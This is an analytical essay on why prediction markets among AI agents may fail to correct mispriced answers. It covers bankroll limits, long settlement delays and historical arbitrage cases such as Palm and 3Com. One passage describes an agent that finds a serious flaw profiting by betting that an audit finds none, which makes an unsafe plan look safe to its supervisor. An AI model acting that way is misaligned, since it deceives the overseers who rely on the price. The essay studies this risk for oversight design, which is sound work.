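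| Cost | In a financial market | In an LMSR market among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental risk | The asset may pay less than expected | Present in every bet, since a contract pays 0 or 1 |
| Noise trader risk | The price may get worse before the trader sells | Absent if agents hold contracts until settlement |
| Short-selling costs | The trader has to borrow the asset in order to bet against it | Absent, since an agent can buy the opposite contract |
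| Borrowing limits | Lenders demand a deposit, and more if the price moves the wrong way | Agents can't borrow and pay in full at the start |
| Limits on investors' money | Investors may withdraw after a loss | Losing bets shrink the bankroll, and the operator may cut it further |

Agents pay in full, so nobody can demand more money from them while a question is open, and the bond trader's problem can't arise within a single question. But an agent can still have too little money to correct the price, and losses on earlier questions can leave it with even less. Long waits before settlement make the shortage worse, because an agent can't use money tied up in one contract to correct the price of another.

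### What a bankroll can buy

By the LMSR cost formula, an agent that spends its whole bankroll B on an outcome priced at p can raise the price to

1 − (1 − p)e^(−B/b)

With b = 100, an agent with 100 credits can raise the price of a true outcome from 0.10 to about 0.67. Raising it to 0.90 would cost about 220 credits, and raising it to 0.99 about 450. Two mistaken agents with 100 credits each could have caused the low starting price, since pushing it down from 0.50 to 0.10 costs about 161 credits.

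| Bankroll | Highest price from a start of 0.10 | Highest price from a start of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Raising a price to 0.50 never costs more than 69.3 credits at b = 100, however low the price starts, because contracts on an outcome that nobody believes in are very cheap. One agent with a full bankroll can therefore reverse the market's answer, though it can't make the market confident in the new one. Begin and colleagues write that overturning a confident consensus takes prohibitive capital, but this depends on what counts as overturning it.

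The correct agent may also be unable to keep the answer reversed. Suppose it has spent all its credits and the price stands at 0.67. A mistaken agent that still has 100 credits can push the price back down to 0.25, and the correct agent cannot respond. A supervisor would then read 0.25 as the market's estimate, even though one trader had found the error and staked everything on it.

Agents that share a belief can combine their money. In *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015), Devanur, Dudík and colleagues proved that under the LMSR, two traders with the same beliefs move the price exactly as far as one trader with both budgets. Three agents with 100 credits each could therefore take the price from 0.10 past 0.90. Not every market maker has this property. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) reports simulations of a different market maker. In these, a sequence of traders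 with limited budgets and the same belief also brought the price to that belief, but more slowly when their budgets were smaller. Both results depend on several agents having found the error, so neither helps an agent that is the only one to have found it.

A small budget can slow the correction of prices. With more than two outcomes, it can also mean that a trader's best affordable trade doesn't move prices towards its belief. Devanur and colleagues cite earlier work by Fortnow and Sami showing that there are always some prices, beliefs and budgets for which this happens.

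A lone correct agent can nearly triple its bankroll if the outcome settles as true, because the 100 credits that raise the price from 0.10 to 0.67 buy about 290 contracts. It would then have enough money to raise the price to 0.90 on the next question with a similar mispricing.

### After a run of unlucky settlements

The agent may also lose before it gets that chance. In the experiments by Begin and colleagues, an agent spends a fraction of its bankroll equal to its confidence minus the price, up to 95%. Suppose an agent disagrees with the majority, has a confidence of 0.8, and is right four times in five. When its answer costs 0.50, it stakes 30% of its bankroll. Three losses in a row take it from 100 credits to 34. Over 50 questions, it has about a 27% chance of losing three in a row at least once.

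Suppose an agent that has lost part of its bankroll is the only one to spot an error on a question where the true outcome is priced at 0.10. It can raise the price only to 0.36, whereas a full bankroll would have let it reach 0.67. The market still favors the wrong answer, even though the agent understands the question as well as it would have before the losses.

Shleifer and Vishny's parameter a describes how strongly an agent's bankroll depends on its past results. Resetting every bankroll after each question corresponds to a = 0, and letting wealth persist corresponds to a = 1. If the operator also moves credits from agents with poor results to agents with good ones, a is above 1. At a = 1.2, the agent in the example would have 26 credits left after its three losses and could raise the price only to 0.31.

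Cutting the agent's credits is reasonable given what the operator can see. Suppose the operator initially thinks a new agent is equally likely to be skilled, meaning right 80% of the time, or guessing. Three losses in a row are nearly 16 times as likely from a guesser, so the operator should now be 94% sure that the agent is guessing. If the agent had been right on 20 of 25 questions before those losses, the odds would still be about eight to one that it is skilled. Shleifer and Vishny expect the same difference between new hedge funds and established ones. They conclude that established funds earn more in the long run because they still have money when prices are furthest from value.

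The comparison with investors does not fully hold for a market on unrelated questions. In the financial model, the arbitrageur loses money just when buying becomes most profitable, because the same fall in price causes both. When questions are unrelated, a loss on one does not help predict how wrong the price will be on the next. The financial pattern returns if the same mistake affects many questions. For example, if the majority holds a misconception and the judge shares it, a correct agent loses its credits on the subject where prices most need correcting.

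If an AI agent uses one bankroll for many questions, heavy losses on chemistry questions will leave it with less to stake on a question about a security flaw. Gromb and Vayanos describe a similar effect in financial markets. They find that when arbitrageurs can move capital between markets, trading conditions in each market generally become steadier, but losses in one market can spread to the others.

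Training can work in the same way. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes artificial prediction markets in which each agent consists of a budget and a betting rule, and training changes the budget according to how accurate the agent's predictions are. A language model trained on its trading profits may have no budget, but training still makes behaviour that lost money less common. A large training step after a few unlucky questions could therefore remove a habit that would have been profitable over many. Averaging the results of many questions before each step reduces this risk.

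What the score measures also matters. De Long and colleagues found that noise traders don't necessarily lose their influence when new investors copy whichever strategy has recently earned more. They do lose it if the newcomers also account for each strategy's risk.

### Issuing more credits

Shleifer and Vishny doubt that outside money will rescue a financial market in trouble, because few outsiders understand the trade. The operator of an AI market, by contrast, can create more credits. This doesn't raise the operator's maximum loss as market maker, which is b ln N regardless of how many credits the agents hold. Lowering b has the same effect on prices, because how far an agent can move a price depends only on the ratio of its bankroll to b. At b = 45.5, an agent with 100 credits could raise a price from 0.10 to 0.90, but every correct trade would earn proportionally less.

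Both changes strengthen mistaken agents as much as correct ones. If every agent had unlimited credits and cared only about expected profit, each would move the price all the way to its own belief. If nine agents believed 0.10 and one believed 0.90, the final price would depend on who traded last, unless the agents learned from one another's trades. Giving extra credits only to the correct agent would avoid this, but an operator that could identify that agent would not need the market.

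Limited budgets also protect the price. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) shows that with limited budgets, malicious traders can do only limited damage, while traders with good information can expect to profit and gain influence over time. Giving traders unlimited credits removes the limit on damage, and giving them equal credits on every question stops well-informed traders from gaining influence.

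### Resetting bankrolls

If every agent starts each question with the same bankroll, bad luck on earlier questions can't remove an agent's influence on the price, but the market also stops giving more weight to agents with better records. Suppose the price is the average belief weighted by wealth, and one correct agent is at 0.90 while nine mistaken ones are at 0.10. With equal bankrolls, the price is 0.18. If the correct agent had earned half of all the credits through its record, the price would be 0.50. If it had fallen to 34 credits while the others still had 100 each, the price would be 0.13. In this example, resetting bankrolls moves the price 0.05 closer to the correct agent's belief when that agent has been unlucky, and 0.32 further away when its wealth reflects its accuracy.

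Weighting forecasters by wealth can be very useful. Luo and colleagues analysed a wagering scheme in which agents predict honestly and reinvest everything they have earned. Each agent's wealth then follows the multiplicative-weights rule, a standard learning method that raises or lowers each forecaster's weight by a factor that depends on its latest score. The combined forecast matches Bayesian model averaging, which weights forecasters by how well they have predicted so far. This result does not establish whether wealth is as good a record of past accuracy outside such a scheme.

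An operator could compromise by setting a minimum bankroll, so that an unlucky agent can always move the price somewhat, or by basing bankrolls on results over several hundred questions. A minimum of 70 credits at b = 100 would let any agent raise any lower price to 0.50. However, a consistently mistaken agent could then raise a correct low price to 0.50 on every question.

### Making agents indifferent to risk

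Human investors usually dislike risk, but a developer could train agents to maximise expected profit alone. These agents would demand no extra return for the chance that a sound bet loses. This addresses the first group of costs in Gromb and Vayanos's list, but not the shortage of capital. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs are already indifferent to risk, and the price in their example still falls to 0.7636.

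Lowering traders' risk aversion doesn't favour informed traders, because noise traders who mind risk less also bet more. In the equation from De Long and colleagues, setting risk aversion (γ) close to zero removes the discount for risk but leaves the two terms for noise traders' opinions.

A risk-neutral agent can go broke if its bankroll carries over from one question to the next. Because it cares only about expected profit, it stakes everything whenever it can't afford to move the price all the way to its own probability estimate. If it did this on ten questions in a row, with an 80% chance of being right on each, it would have an 11% chance of having any credits left. Such agents need their bankrolls reset regularly, but then the market no longer weights them by track record.

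### Securing funds in advance

Some arbitrageurs protect themselves by raising money that investors can't withdraw. Hombert and Thesmar (2014) found in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage* that hedge funds whose contracts restrict withdrawals recover faster after a bad year. In the model in their earlier working paper, *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, some arbitrageurs always obtain stable funding, and its advantage shrinks as more arbitrageurs obtain it. This is evidence that market participants can partly solve the problem of performance-based withdrawals themselves.

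This protection may leave investors stuck with a bad manager for years, which is how Shleifer and Vishny explain why such restrictions were uncommon. In 1993, US funds that never return investors' money on demand held $20.1 billion of US shares, compared with $617 billion for ordinary mutual funds. Hombert and Thesmar also found that the protected funds' returns were more volatile. An operator could similarly promise not to cut an agent's credits for, say, the next 200 questions. That would let a skilled agent survive a bad run, but it would also let an unskilled one keep distorting prices until the promise expired.

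### Publishing the evidence

A trader with little money can also persuade others to trade. Ljungqvist and Qian (2014), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied investors with small funds who spent heavily on finding overvalued companies and then published their findings. Shareholders sold, the price fell, and the investors profited without having to push the price down themselves. In an AI market, an agent that attached a checkable proof of a security flaw to its trade would need very few credits, because every agent that checked the proof would trade on it too.

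This works only if other traders can verify the evidence and the agent is willing to share it. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* found that letting traders post public comments didn't make markets more accurate. In 99% of the markets, the agents' public messages were on average shorter than their private reasoning and differed from it in content.

The same experiment shows that a market can fail to reach the correct answer even when traders have enough capital. In the two easiest of its four settings, the median market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1, so the traders had enough credits to move the price nearly all the way. In the hardest setting the median was 0.5. Newer models, tested in April 2026, did better in the three easier settings. In the hardest one they failed about as often, but their prices were more often close to 0.5 than confidently wrong. More credits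 would not have helped there, because the difficulty was working out what other traders' bets implied about their information.

### Designs without bankrolls

Market making, peer prediction and payment for useful information have no bankrolls, so losses on earlier questions can't stop a trader from correcting an error on the current one. The same is true of the one-time wagers designed by Luo and colleagues, which still give more weight to models that expect to do better. The operator has to cover any shortfall in the payments, but can cap it in advance at an amount that doesn't depend on the number of models or the size of their wagers.

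None of these designs has the protection that Abernethy and colleagues found in limited budgets. A market trader who has been wrong a hundred times has little money left to move the price. In market making, a trader that has repeatedly misled the forecaster can do so again just as easily, unless training has changed its behaviour or taught the forecaster to ignore it.

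## Questions that take a long time to settle

An agent may find an error, have enough credits to correct it, and still leave the price alone because the contract won't pay for years. Horizon risk is the risk and cost of holding a correct position for a long or unknown time before settlement. It has three parts:

- The trader gives up whatever the stake could have earned elsewhere.
- The trader may not know when the contract will settle, or whether it ever will.
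- The price may get worse in the meantime, which hurts a trader who has to sell early.

Most of the evidence concerns the forgone return, which is also the easiest part to calculate.

### The no-correction band

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out when a trader who cares only about expected profit will stay out of a market. Let β be what one dollar would grow to elsewhere by the settlement date. At 5% a year, β is 1.05 after one year and about 1.63 after ten. A trader who puts the probability at q will buy at price p only if the expected payment, q, is more than pβ, which is what the stake would otherwise have become. Betting against the proposition costs 1 − p, so the trader does that only if 1 − q is more than (1 − p)β. The trader therefore does nothing at any price in the range

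q/β < p < 1 − (1 − q)/β

Suppose the true probability that a research plan is safe is 0.97, and a contract on its safety will settle in ten years. No risk-neutral trader would then profit from correcting a price between about 0.60 and 0.98. At a price of 0.70, a trader who knows the true probability expects to gain 39% over the ten years, but the same money would gain 63% elsewhere. A supervisor would read that price as a 30% chance that the plan is unsafe, which is ten times the true figure.

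The table shows how this no-correction band changes with the time to settlement, still at a 5% opportunity cost. In the last two rows, the market invests the stakes and pays the accumulated interest to the winner.

| Time to settlement | Interest on stakes | Bottom of the band | Top of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 0.966 | 0.970 |
| One year | None | 0.924 | 0.971 |
| Two years | None | 0.880 | 0.973 |
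| Five years | None | 0.760 | 0.976 |
| Ten years | None | 0.596 | 0.982 |
| Ten years | 4% a year | 0.881 | 0.973 |
| Ten years | 5% a year | 0.970 | 0.970 |

The width of the band is 1 − 1/β, whatever the true probability. For ten years at 5%, that is 0.39. The true probability determines where the band lies. When it is 0.97, nearly all of the band is below the true value, so most of the remaining errors are prices that are too low. At 0.03, the band runs from 0.02 to 0.40, and most of the remaining errors are prices that are too high. At 0.50, the band extends equally far above and below the true value. On the ten-year question, nobody would buy above 0.61, even if they were certain the plan was safe.

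The band shows which errors can survive, but the actual price depends on what the other traders believe. Page and Clemen proved that a little discounting pushes the price towards 0.50 if traders' beliefs cluster around a single value. When the price is high, buyers have to stake more than sellers, so more buyers drop out and the price falls. The reverse happens when the price is low. Simulated markets with 10,000 traders showed the same effect, including when the traders disliked risk.

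Antweiler gave a similar explanation in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*. Some traders stay out because they can earn more elsewhere, and the two sides of a bet put different amounts of money at risk. If a contract worth 0.20 trades at 0.18, a buyer stakes 0.18 for an expected gain of 0.02, a return of 11%. If it trades at 0.22, a trader betting against it stakes 0.78 for the same expected gain, a return of under 3%. When the contract takes two years to settle and other investments return 5% a year, only the buyer has a reason to trade. Trading would therefore correct the price that is too low but not the one that is too high.

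### Evidence from real markets

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an online exchange. These markets generally lasted more than a month, whereas most earlier studies had looked at short-term markets. Events priced at 0.20 happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 0.80 happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias towards 0.50 was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

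Page and Clemen then checked whether a trader could have profited from the bias. A simple rule of buying above 0.50 and selling below it earned an average return of 9.55% in the later half of the data. A more detailed rule, fitted to the earlier half, earned 5.25%. A discount rate of 15% a year would cancel the gains from the fitted rule, and 25% would cancel those from the simple one. Only traders with fairly low discount rates could therefore have profited with these rules, although they thought better strategies would have earned more.

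Page and Clemen's model doesn't explain everything in the data. It implies that nobody motivated by profit should buy at very high prices long before settlement, but some traders did, and prices close to 0 and 1 looked quite accurate. They suggest that some of these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price.

More recent data make it possible to separate the cost of waiting from doubt about the outcome. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) studied contracts on Polymarket, a large online prediction market, where one side had stayed at 0.90 or above for at least a week. For example, the "no" side of a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 traded at around 0.96 for months, and a buyer at that price earned about 4.2% by waiting. People had staked some $3.3 million on the question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return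 Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

Contracts priced at 0.90 or above were underpriced by about 1.7 percentage points more for each additional 100 days before settlement. Gebele and Matthes estimated that traders were demanding an average return of 3.1% to 6.9% a year, depending on the estimation method. Adjusting prices for that return removed 48% to 88% of the relationship between delay and underpricing. The reduction was slightly larger when they estimated the return from one set of events and applied it to another. The estimated returns may be too high, because part of what they measured may be real doubt about the outcomes.

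Longer markets are sometimes less biased than shorter ones. Restocchi, McGroarty and Gerding, in *The Temporal Evolution of Mispricing in Prediction Markets*, examined 3,363 political markets on the site PredictIt and found no significant average bias in those that lasted more than 50 days, but a clear bias in shorter ones. Long markets tend to concern important events and attract more money, which may improve their prices. On the day before they closed, however, the longest markets were the most biased. The return bettors forgo by tying up money for one day is far too small to explain this, and Restocchi and colleagues suspect that late bettors were following the crowd. In a much larger sample of 353 million trades, Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that prices were generally closer to 0.50 when settlement was distant, though this varied widely by topic.

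### Unknown dates and early sales

Settlement can come well after the facts are clear. On Polymarket, someone has to propose an outcome, others have two hours to challenge it, and a dispute can lead to a vote. Gebele and Matthes found traders accepting 0.999 for contracts they had already won, to get their money a few hours sooner.

An uncertain settlement date doesn't necessarily discourage a trader who cares only about expected profit. Suppose the ten-year question is equally likely to settle after one year or after nineteen. The average wait is still ten years, but the trader gains more from the chance of early payment than they lose from the risk of a long delay, so the bottom of the band rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The greater danger for this trader is that the contract never settles. If there is a 20% chance of that and the market doesn't return the stakes, the bottom of the band falls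 from 0.60 to 0.48. A trader who dislikes risk, or needs the money by a certain date, will also mind the uncertainty itself.

A trader who has to sell before a question settles may get a lower price because other traders need cash too. According to the blog post *Will Jesus Christ Return in an Election Year*, Polymarket's prices for some almost impossible election results rose from about 0.3% in late October 2024 to about 1.5% on election day, because people who had bet against those results urgently needed cash for other bets. Someone who had paid 0.997 for a "no" contract could then sell it for only about 0.985, even though the result had not become more likely. This is related to noise trader risk, except that the sellers had not changed their beliefs.

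### Testing delay with language models

Traders in real markets on distant events also tend to have less information, so it is hard to tell how much of the markets' error comes from the delay. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, avoided this problem by simulating markets with the same information and different settlement dates.

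Each market had ten traders, all using the language model GPT-5.2. Half were instructed to have a high tolerance for risk and the other half a medium one. Each trader received $10,000 and saw 200 random draws from the event's true probability, which was either 0.05 or 0.95. They traded for ten rounds and then invested their remaining cash in a safe asset or a risky one.

Maresca ran 100 markets in each of four conditions. The event settled in either four days or two years, and contracts either earned interest or did not. Over two years, the safe asset paid 8% and the risky one had an expected return of 20%, while over four days both returns were negligible.

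| Result at the end of trading | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between price and true probability, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between price and traders' average belief, in percentage points | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Share of wealth held in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
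| Gap between best buying and selling offers, in percentage points | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Total trading over all rounds | $135,239 | $120,057 | $143,590 | $157,395 |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the average pricing error by 0.72 percentage points. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model to fit the experiment predicted a bias of about 6 points. Interest removed about 83% of the increase in error and restored most of the money traders had withheld from the market.

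The effect on accuracy is less certain than the effect on participation. When Maresca measured the final price as the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers, the increase in error was only 0.40 points and no longer statistically significant. Averaged over all ten rounds, the effect was smaller but significant by either measure.

Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, and compares the experiment's result with the much larger biases on Intrade. But the experiment used true probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, while the large Intrade biases were at prices of 0.20 and 0.80. Page and Clemen also found little bias at the extremes of their data.

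### Were the traders patient?

The small pricing error could mean that the language models were willing to wait, or that they ignored the delay. They didn't ignore it completely, because their holdings fell from 74.9% to 16.9% of wealth. The gap between prices and beliefs also widened, as one would expect if traders saw errors and decided they weren't worth correcting.

However, some traders who kept money in the market seem to have held the likely outcome at prices that didn't compensate them for waiting. Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.95 was priced at 0.92, an error of 0.03, which is about the average for the two-year markets. A buyer would expect to gain 3.3% in two years, compared with 8% from the safe asset. A risk-neutral buyer would have to put the probability above 0.993 to prefer the contract. A trader that started with no opinion could justify that estimate from its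 own draws only if all 200 had favoured the event, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 25,000.

This would explain how participation could collapse while prices stayed fairly accurate. Most of the money left because of the delay, and the remaining traders set prices as though the delay hardly mattered. If so, the accuracy may not last through further training, because agents that learned to maximise profit would stop making these trades. The error could then grow towards the 6 points the model predicts.

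The experiment also left out most horizon risk. The traders knew the settlement date, and no time passed between rounds, so nobody had to sell at a bad moment halfway through the two years. Maresca also excluded traders with a low tolerance for risk because they rarely bought contracts in trial runs.

### Paying interest on stakes

Paying traders interest narrows the no-correction band because it replaces some of the return they give up by tying up their money. Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts, began paying interest in October 2024, and Polymarket began paying it on selected markets in September 2025. When Maresca wrote, Kalshi paid 3.25% a year and Polymarket paid 4%. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stayed closer to a price of 1 on Kalshi than similar contracts did on Polymarket, but the two exchanges differ in many other ways, so interest may not explain the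 difference.

The interest rate has to match what the trader could earn elsewhere, which varies between traders. Intrade paid interest on balances over $20,000, and its long-term prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that the best traders may have had the most to lose by waiting. Someone who earns 2% on each trade gains over 10% from five trades in a row, so a bank's interest rate is poor compensation for missing them. Antweiler proposed that the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect each trader's attitude to risk.

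An interest rate that is too high causes a different problem. Gebele and Matthes point out that a trader may be able to collect Polymarket's rewards by holding both "yes" and "no" contracts, which earns interest without expressing any opinion about the event. Calculating interest on the contracts' current value, as in Maresca's experiment and on the exchanges, also causes a problem. A trader who paid $500 for contracts now worth $250 would earn interest on only $250, so a correct trader would earn less as the price moved further from the truth.

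Some markets shorten the wait by returning part of the stake early. Suppose exactly one of three explanations for a fault, A, B or C, is correct, and an agent has bet against both A and B. At least one of those bets must win, so the market can pay the agent for one winning bet immediately and leave it with a contract that pays if C is correct. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain prices were closer to 1 in Polymarket events that allow this conversion, and closer still when there were more possible outcomes. The conversion doesn't help with a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a plan is safe.

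### What waiting costs an AI agent

Credits in an AI market may earn nothing outside it, but an agent can still use them to bet on other questions. If its bankroll carries over, the delay is best measured by the number of profitable bets the agent misses while its stake is tied up. Suppose an agent expects to increase its bankroll by 2% on each ordinary question, and a slow question takes as long to settle as 50 ordinary ones in a row. Then β is 1.02^50, or about 2.7. For a true probability of 0.97, the no-correction band runs from 0.36 to 0.99, even if the delay lasts only a few hours.

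The operator can give each agent a separate allowance of credits for each slow question. Agents cannot spend these credits on anything else, so they give up nothing by waiting. But as with resetting bankrolls, agents with better records would no longer carry more weight in the market.

Training can also make an AI agent impatient. Reinforcement learning methods often multiply a reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.61 of its full value, almost the same discount as ten years at 5% a year. A developer can remove this discount by setting the factor to 1, so an AI agent's patience, unlike a human trader's, is partly a design choice.

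Even a patient agent needs rewards to learn from. If a training run lasts three months and a question about the safety of a research plan settles in five years, the run will end before the market can pay anyone. The developer could train agents on questions that settle quickly and then let them trade on slow ones. This training would reward skill at finding errors that show up soon, which may not be the skill needed to recognise a plan that fails years later.

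Patience also conflicts with the myopia that Hubinger's market-making proposal requires of both models, because a trader that stakes credits now for a payment in five years has to give weight to rewards that far off. Market making avoids the conflict by having a judge settle each question at the end of the run.

### Short-dated substitutes

Another way to get rewards sooner is to bet on a related event that will happen soon. Instead of betting on whether a research plan is safe, traders could bet on whether an audit next month will find a flaw. They would forgo so little return by waiting one month that the delay would allow almost no error in the price, but the price would estimate the chance that the audit finds a flaw rather than the chance that the plan is safe.

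Suppose the plan has a 70% chance of being safe, and the audit catches 40% of unsafe plans and never raises a false alarm. The probability of a clean audit, and so the market price, is then 88%. A supervisor who read that price as the probability of safety would overestimate it by 18 percentage points. Even after a clean audit, the plan would have only about an 80% chance of being safe.

A supervisor who knows how good the audit is can avoid that mistake. The effect on traders' incentives is harder to fix. Suppose an agent discovers a serious flaw and knows the audit can't detect it. Its most profitable trade is to buy "no flaw found", which pushes the price towards 1. The agent profits from its discovery, while the rising price makes the plan look safer to the supervisor.

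A market could instead keep the original question and pay traders each month according to the contract's latest price. This gives the developer regular rewards to train on, but agents can no longer ignore price movements by holding contracts until settlement. An agent that correctly buys at 0.60 will lose money if the price is 0.50 a month later, and training will discourage it from making that trade again.

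Monthly payments don't remove the forgone return either. At 5% a year, a trader won't buy to correct this month's price if it is up to 0.4% below the price expected next month. Over 120 months those gaps compound to the same factor of 1.63, so the price today can still be as low as 0.60 when the true probability is 0.97. Planning to sell early doesn't avoid the problem, because the next buyer will also want a return for waiting.

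Bets on another market's price also give traders a reason to move that price. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* describes how a side market on whether the odds of Christ returning in 2026 would rise above 5% pushed up the odds themselves. In September 2024, Polymarket offered a contract on which candidate would be leading its presidential market on a particular day. Rajiv Sethi, an economist quoted by InGame, described a group of traders betting heavily on Kamala Harris and against Donald Trump in the main market, where she was only about four cents behind. Such traders can still profit if they make more on the side bet than they lose in the main market.

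## Provable errors that lasted in real markets

Anyone who claims that a share price is wrong normally has to defend their own estimate of what the share is worth. A few cases need no estimate because the same asset has two prices. This violates the law of one price, which says that identical assets should cost the same. Arbitrage should quickly remove such violations, but some have lasted for months or years.

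### Palm and 3Com

On March 2, 2000, 3Com, a profitable maker of network equipment, sold 5% of Palm, its handheld computer subsidiary, to the public. 3Com planned to give the other 95% to its shareholders before the end of the year, at a rate of 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Anyone who bought a 3Com share was therefore buying 1.525 Palm shares plus a piece of everything else 3Com owned, including more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

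Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145. It closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, calculated that these prices valued the rest of 3Com at minus $22 billion, although a share can't be worth less than nothing. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the contradiction the next day, but it lasted about two months.

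On paper, a trader could profit by buying 1,000 shares of 3Com for about $82,000, borrowing 1,525 shares of Palm, and selling the borrowed shares for about $145,000. When 3Com handed out its Palm shares, the trader would receive 1,525 of them and return them to the lender. That would leave a gain of about $63,000, plus 1,000 shares in the rest of 3Com.

The difficulty was borrowing the Palm shares. Short-selling means selling borrowed shares, so it requires an owner willing to lend. 3Com owned most of Palm but had legal and tax reasons not to lend its shares. The brokers and institutions that controlled much of the rest had generally agreed not to lend immediately after the sale, and small investors' shares rarely reach the lending market. By mid-March, short sales amounted to 19% of the shares that 3Com had sold to the public. By July the figure was 148%, which is possible because whoever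 buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The gap closed as short sales grew.

Option prices show how much traders would have given up to avoid borrowing shares. A trader can copy a short sale by buying a put option, which gains value when the share falls, and selling a call option, which loses the seller money when the share rises. On March 17, Palm cost $55.25, but a trader who copied a short sale with options that expired in November was in effect selling it for $39.12, or 29% less. Lamont and Thaler found an average difference of 3% for 28 other companies with newly listed options. They concluded that Palm's price was clearly wrong but that hardly anyone could have made money from the error.

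Short-selling costs explain why informed traders didn't push the price down, but not why anyone paid $95.06. Lamont and Thaler think the buyers were irrational or badly informed. Some buyers may have known Palm was overpriced and hoped to resell within days, since its publicly traded shares changed hands about four times as fast as 3Com's.

AI agents don't face the short-selling constraint, because they can buy the opposite contract. The supply of contracts isn't fixed either. An LMSR market maker creates as many as traders will pay for, whereas Palm's eager buyers competed for a small number of shares.

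The constraint could return if a scheme only allowed agents to bet in favor of answers. For example, if agents could stake credits only on proofs they think are correct, an agent that found a mistake in the most popular proof but had no better proof to offer would have no bet to make.

### Parent companies worth less than their subsidiaries

Palm was an extreme case but not the only one. Lamont and Thaler looked for every US company between 1996 and 2000 that sold less than 20% of a subsidiary and announced plans to distribute the rest. They found 18, and in six of them the parent clearly traded for less than the subsidiary shares it had promised to hand out. One of the six gaps closed after two days, while the others lasted about two months or more.

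In *Limited Arbitrage in Equity Markets*, Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford (2002) studied a wider group from 1985 to 2000, including parents that had no plans to distribute their subsidiary shares. One measure of the gap compared the parent's market value with its stake in the subsidiary alone. The other also counted the parent's other assets, minus its debts, at book value.

| What the parent was worth less than | Cases | Ended by December 2000 | Ended with the gap closed | Ended with the gap still open |
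|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its stake in the subsidiary | 70 | 66 | 48 | 18 |
| Its stake plus its other net assets | 82 | 77 | 50 | 27 |

About three in ten of these apparently safe trades therefore ended before the prices came together. By the first measure, takeovers caused 14 of the 18 failures. In November 1999, for example, Cordant Technologies offered to buy all the publicly traded shares of its subsidiary Howmet. Howmet's price jumped while Cordant's barely moved, so a trader who had bought Cordant and sold Howmet short lost 25% in a day. In the other four cases, an exchange removed the parent's shares from trading, sometimes after the parent had pledged its stake as security for loans it couldn't repay.

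The time a trader had to wait also varied, from one day to 2,796 days, with an average of 236 and a median of 92. Mitchell and colleagues found that even among trades in which the prices converged, between a tenth and a quarter, depending on the measure, earned less than a risk-free investment.

A trader could also be right about the final outcome and lose nearly everything. In December 1998, Creative Computers sold 20% of its online auction company, Ubid, and promised to distribute the rest. A few days later, the two share prices implied that Creative's other businesses were worth minus $28 million. A trader who bet on the gap with as much borrowed money as the rules allowed could expect to earn about 45% in six months. Two weeks later, the implied value was minus $766 million. The trader would have had to sell most of the position to meet four demands for more collateral, and would have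 lost 99% by the end. Creative distributed the shares in June 1999, as promised.

Agents that pay in full at the start can't face such demands, and nobody can recall their contracts as a share lender can recall shares. But early termination can still hurt them. Suppose an agent bets on the gap between two contracts on the same question, worded differently, and the operator cancels one and returns the stakes. The agent is left with an ordinary bet on the other, which can lose.

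### Short-selling costs or uncertainty?

Flynn (2003), in *Limited Arbitrage, Segmentation, and Investor Heterogeneity*, names two major obstacles to closing such gaps: short-selling constraints and the risk that noise traders will widen the gaps. Lamont and Thaler regard short-selling constraints as the chief obstacle in their cases. Mitchell and colleagues think imperfect information mattered most, because traders couldn't be sure what they were buying.

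Price reactions to news support the second view. When parent companies announced a distribution date or approval from the tax authority, most of the remaining gap closed within about three days, although no more shares had become available to borrow. Traders also had few earlier cases to learn from, and even someone who had specialised in these trades for 13 years would have seen nothing like the Ubid episode.

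For Palm itself, the options prices support Lamont and Thaler. A position built from options pays the same whether or not 3Com distributes its shares, so doubts about the distribution can't explain why Palm shares cost so much more than the equivalent position. Both obstacles probably mattered. In AI markets, contracts that pay on "no" remove the short-selling constraint, but the uncertainty remains because an agent that sees two contradictory prices still has to work out whether the two contracts mean the same thing and will settle the same way.

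Traders don't seem to have learned enough from the 1990s to remove these gaps. In *Law of One Price Violation in Parent-Subsidiary Relations*, Anderson and Jansen (2025) still found US parent companies trading for less than their stakes in subsidiaries were worth. They report that the gaps persist and that traders can profit from them.

### Royal Dutch and Shell

Unlike the gap in Palm's case, the one between Royal Dutch and Shell had no date, even an approximate one, by which it had to close. The two listed companies jointly owned one oil business and divided its income 60 to 40, so Royal Dutch's shares should always have been worth one and a half times as much in total as Shell's. Froot and Dabora showed in 1999 that they weren't. Lamont and Thaler add that Royal Dutch later became the more expensive of the two, possibly because it was in the S&P 500 and funds that copy the index had to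 buy it.

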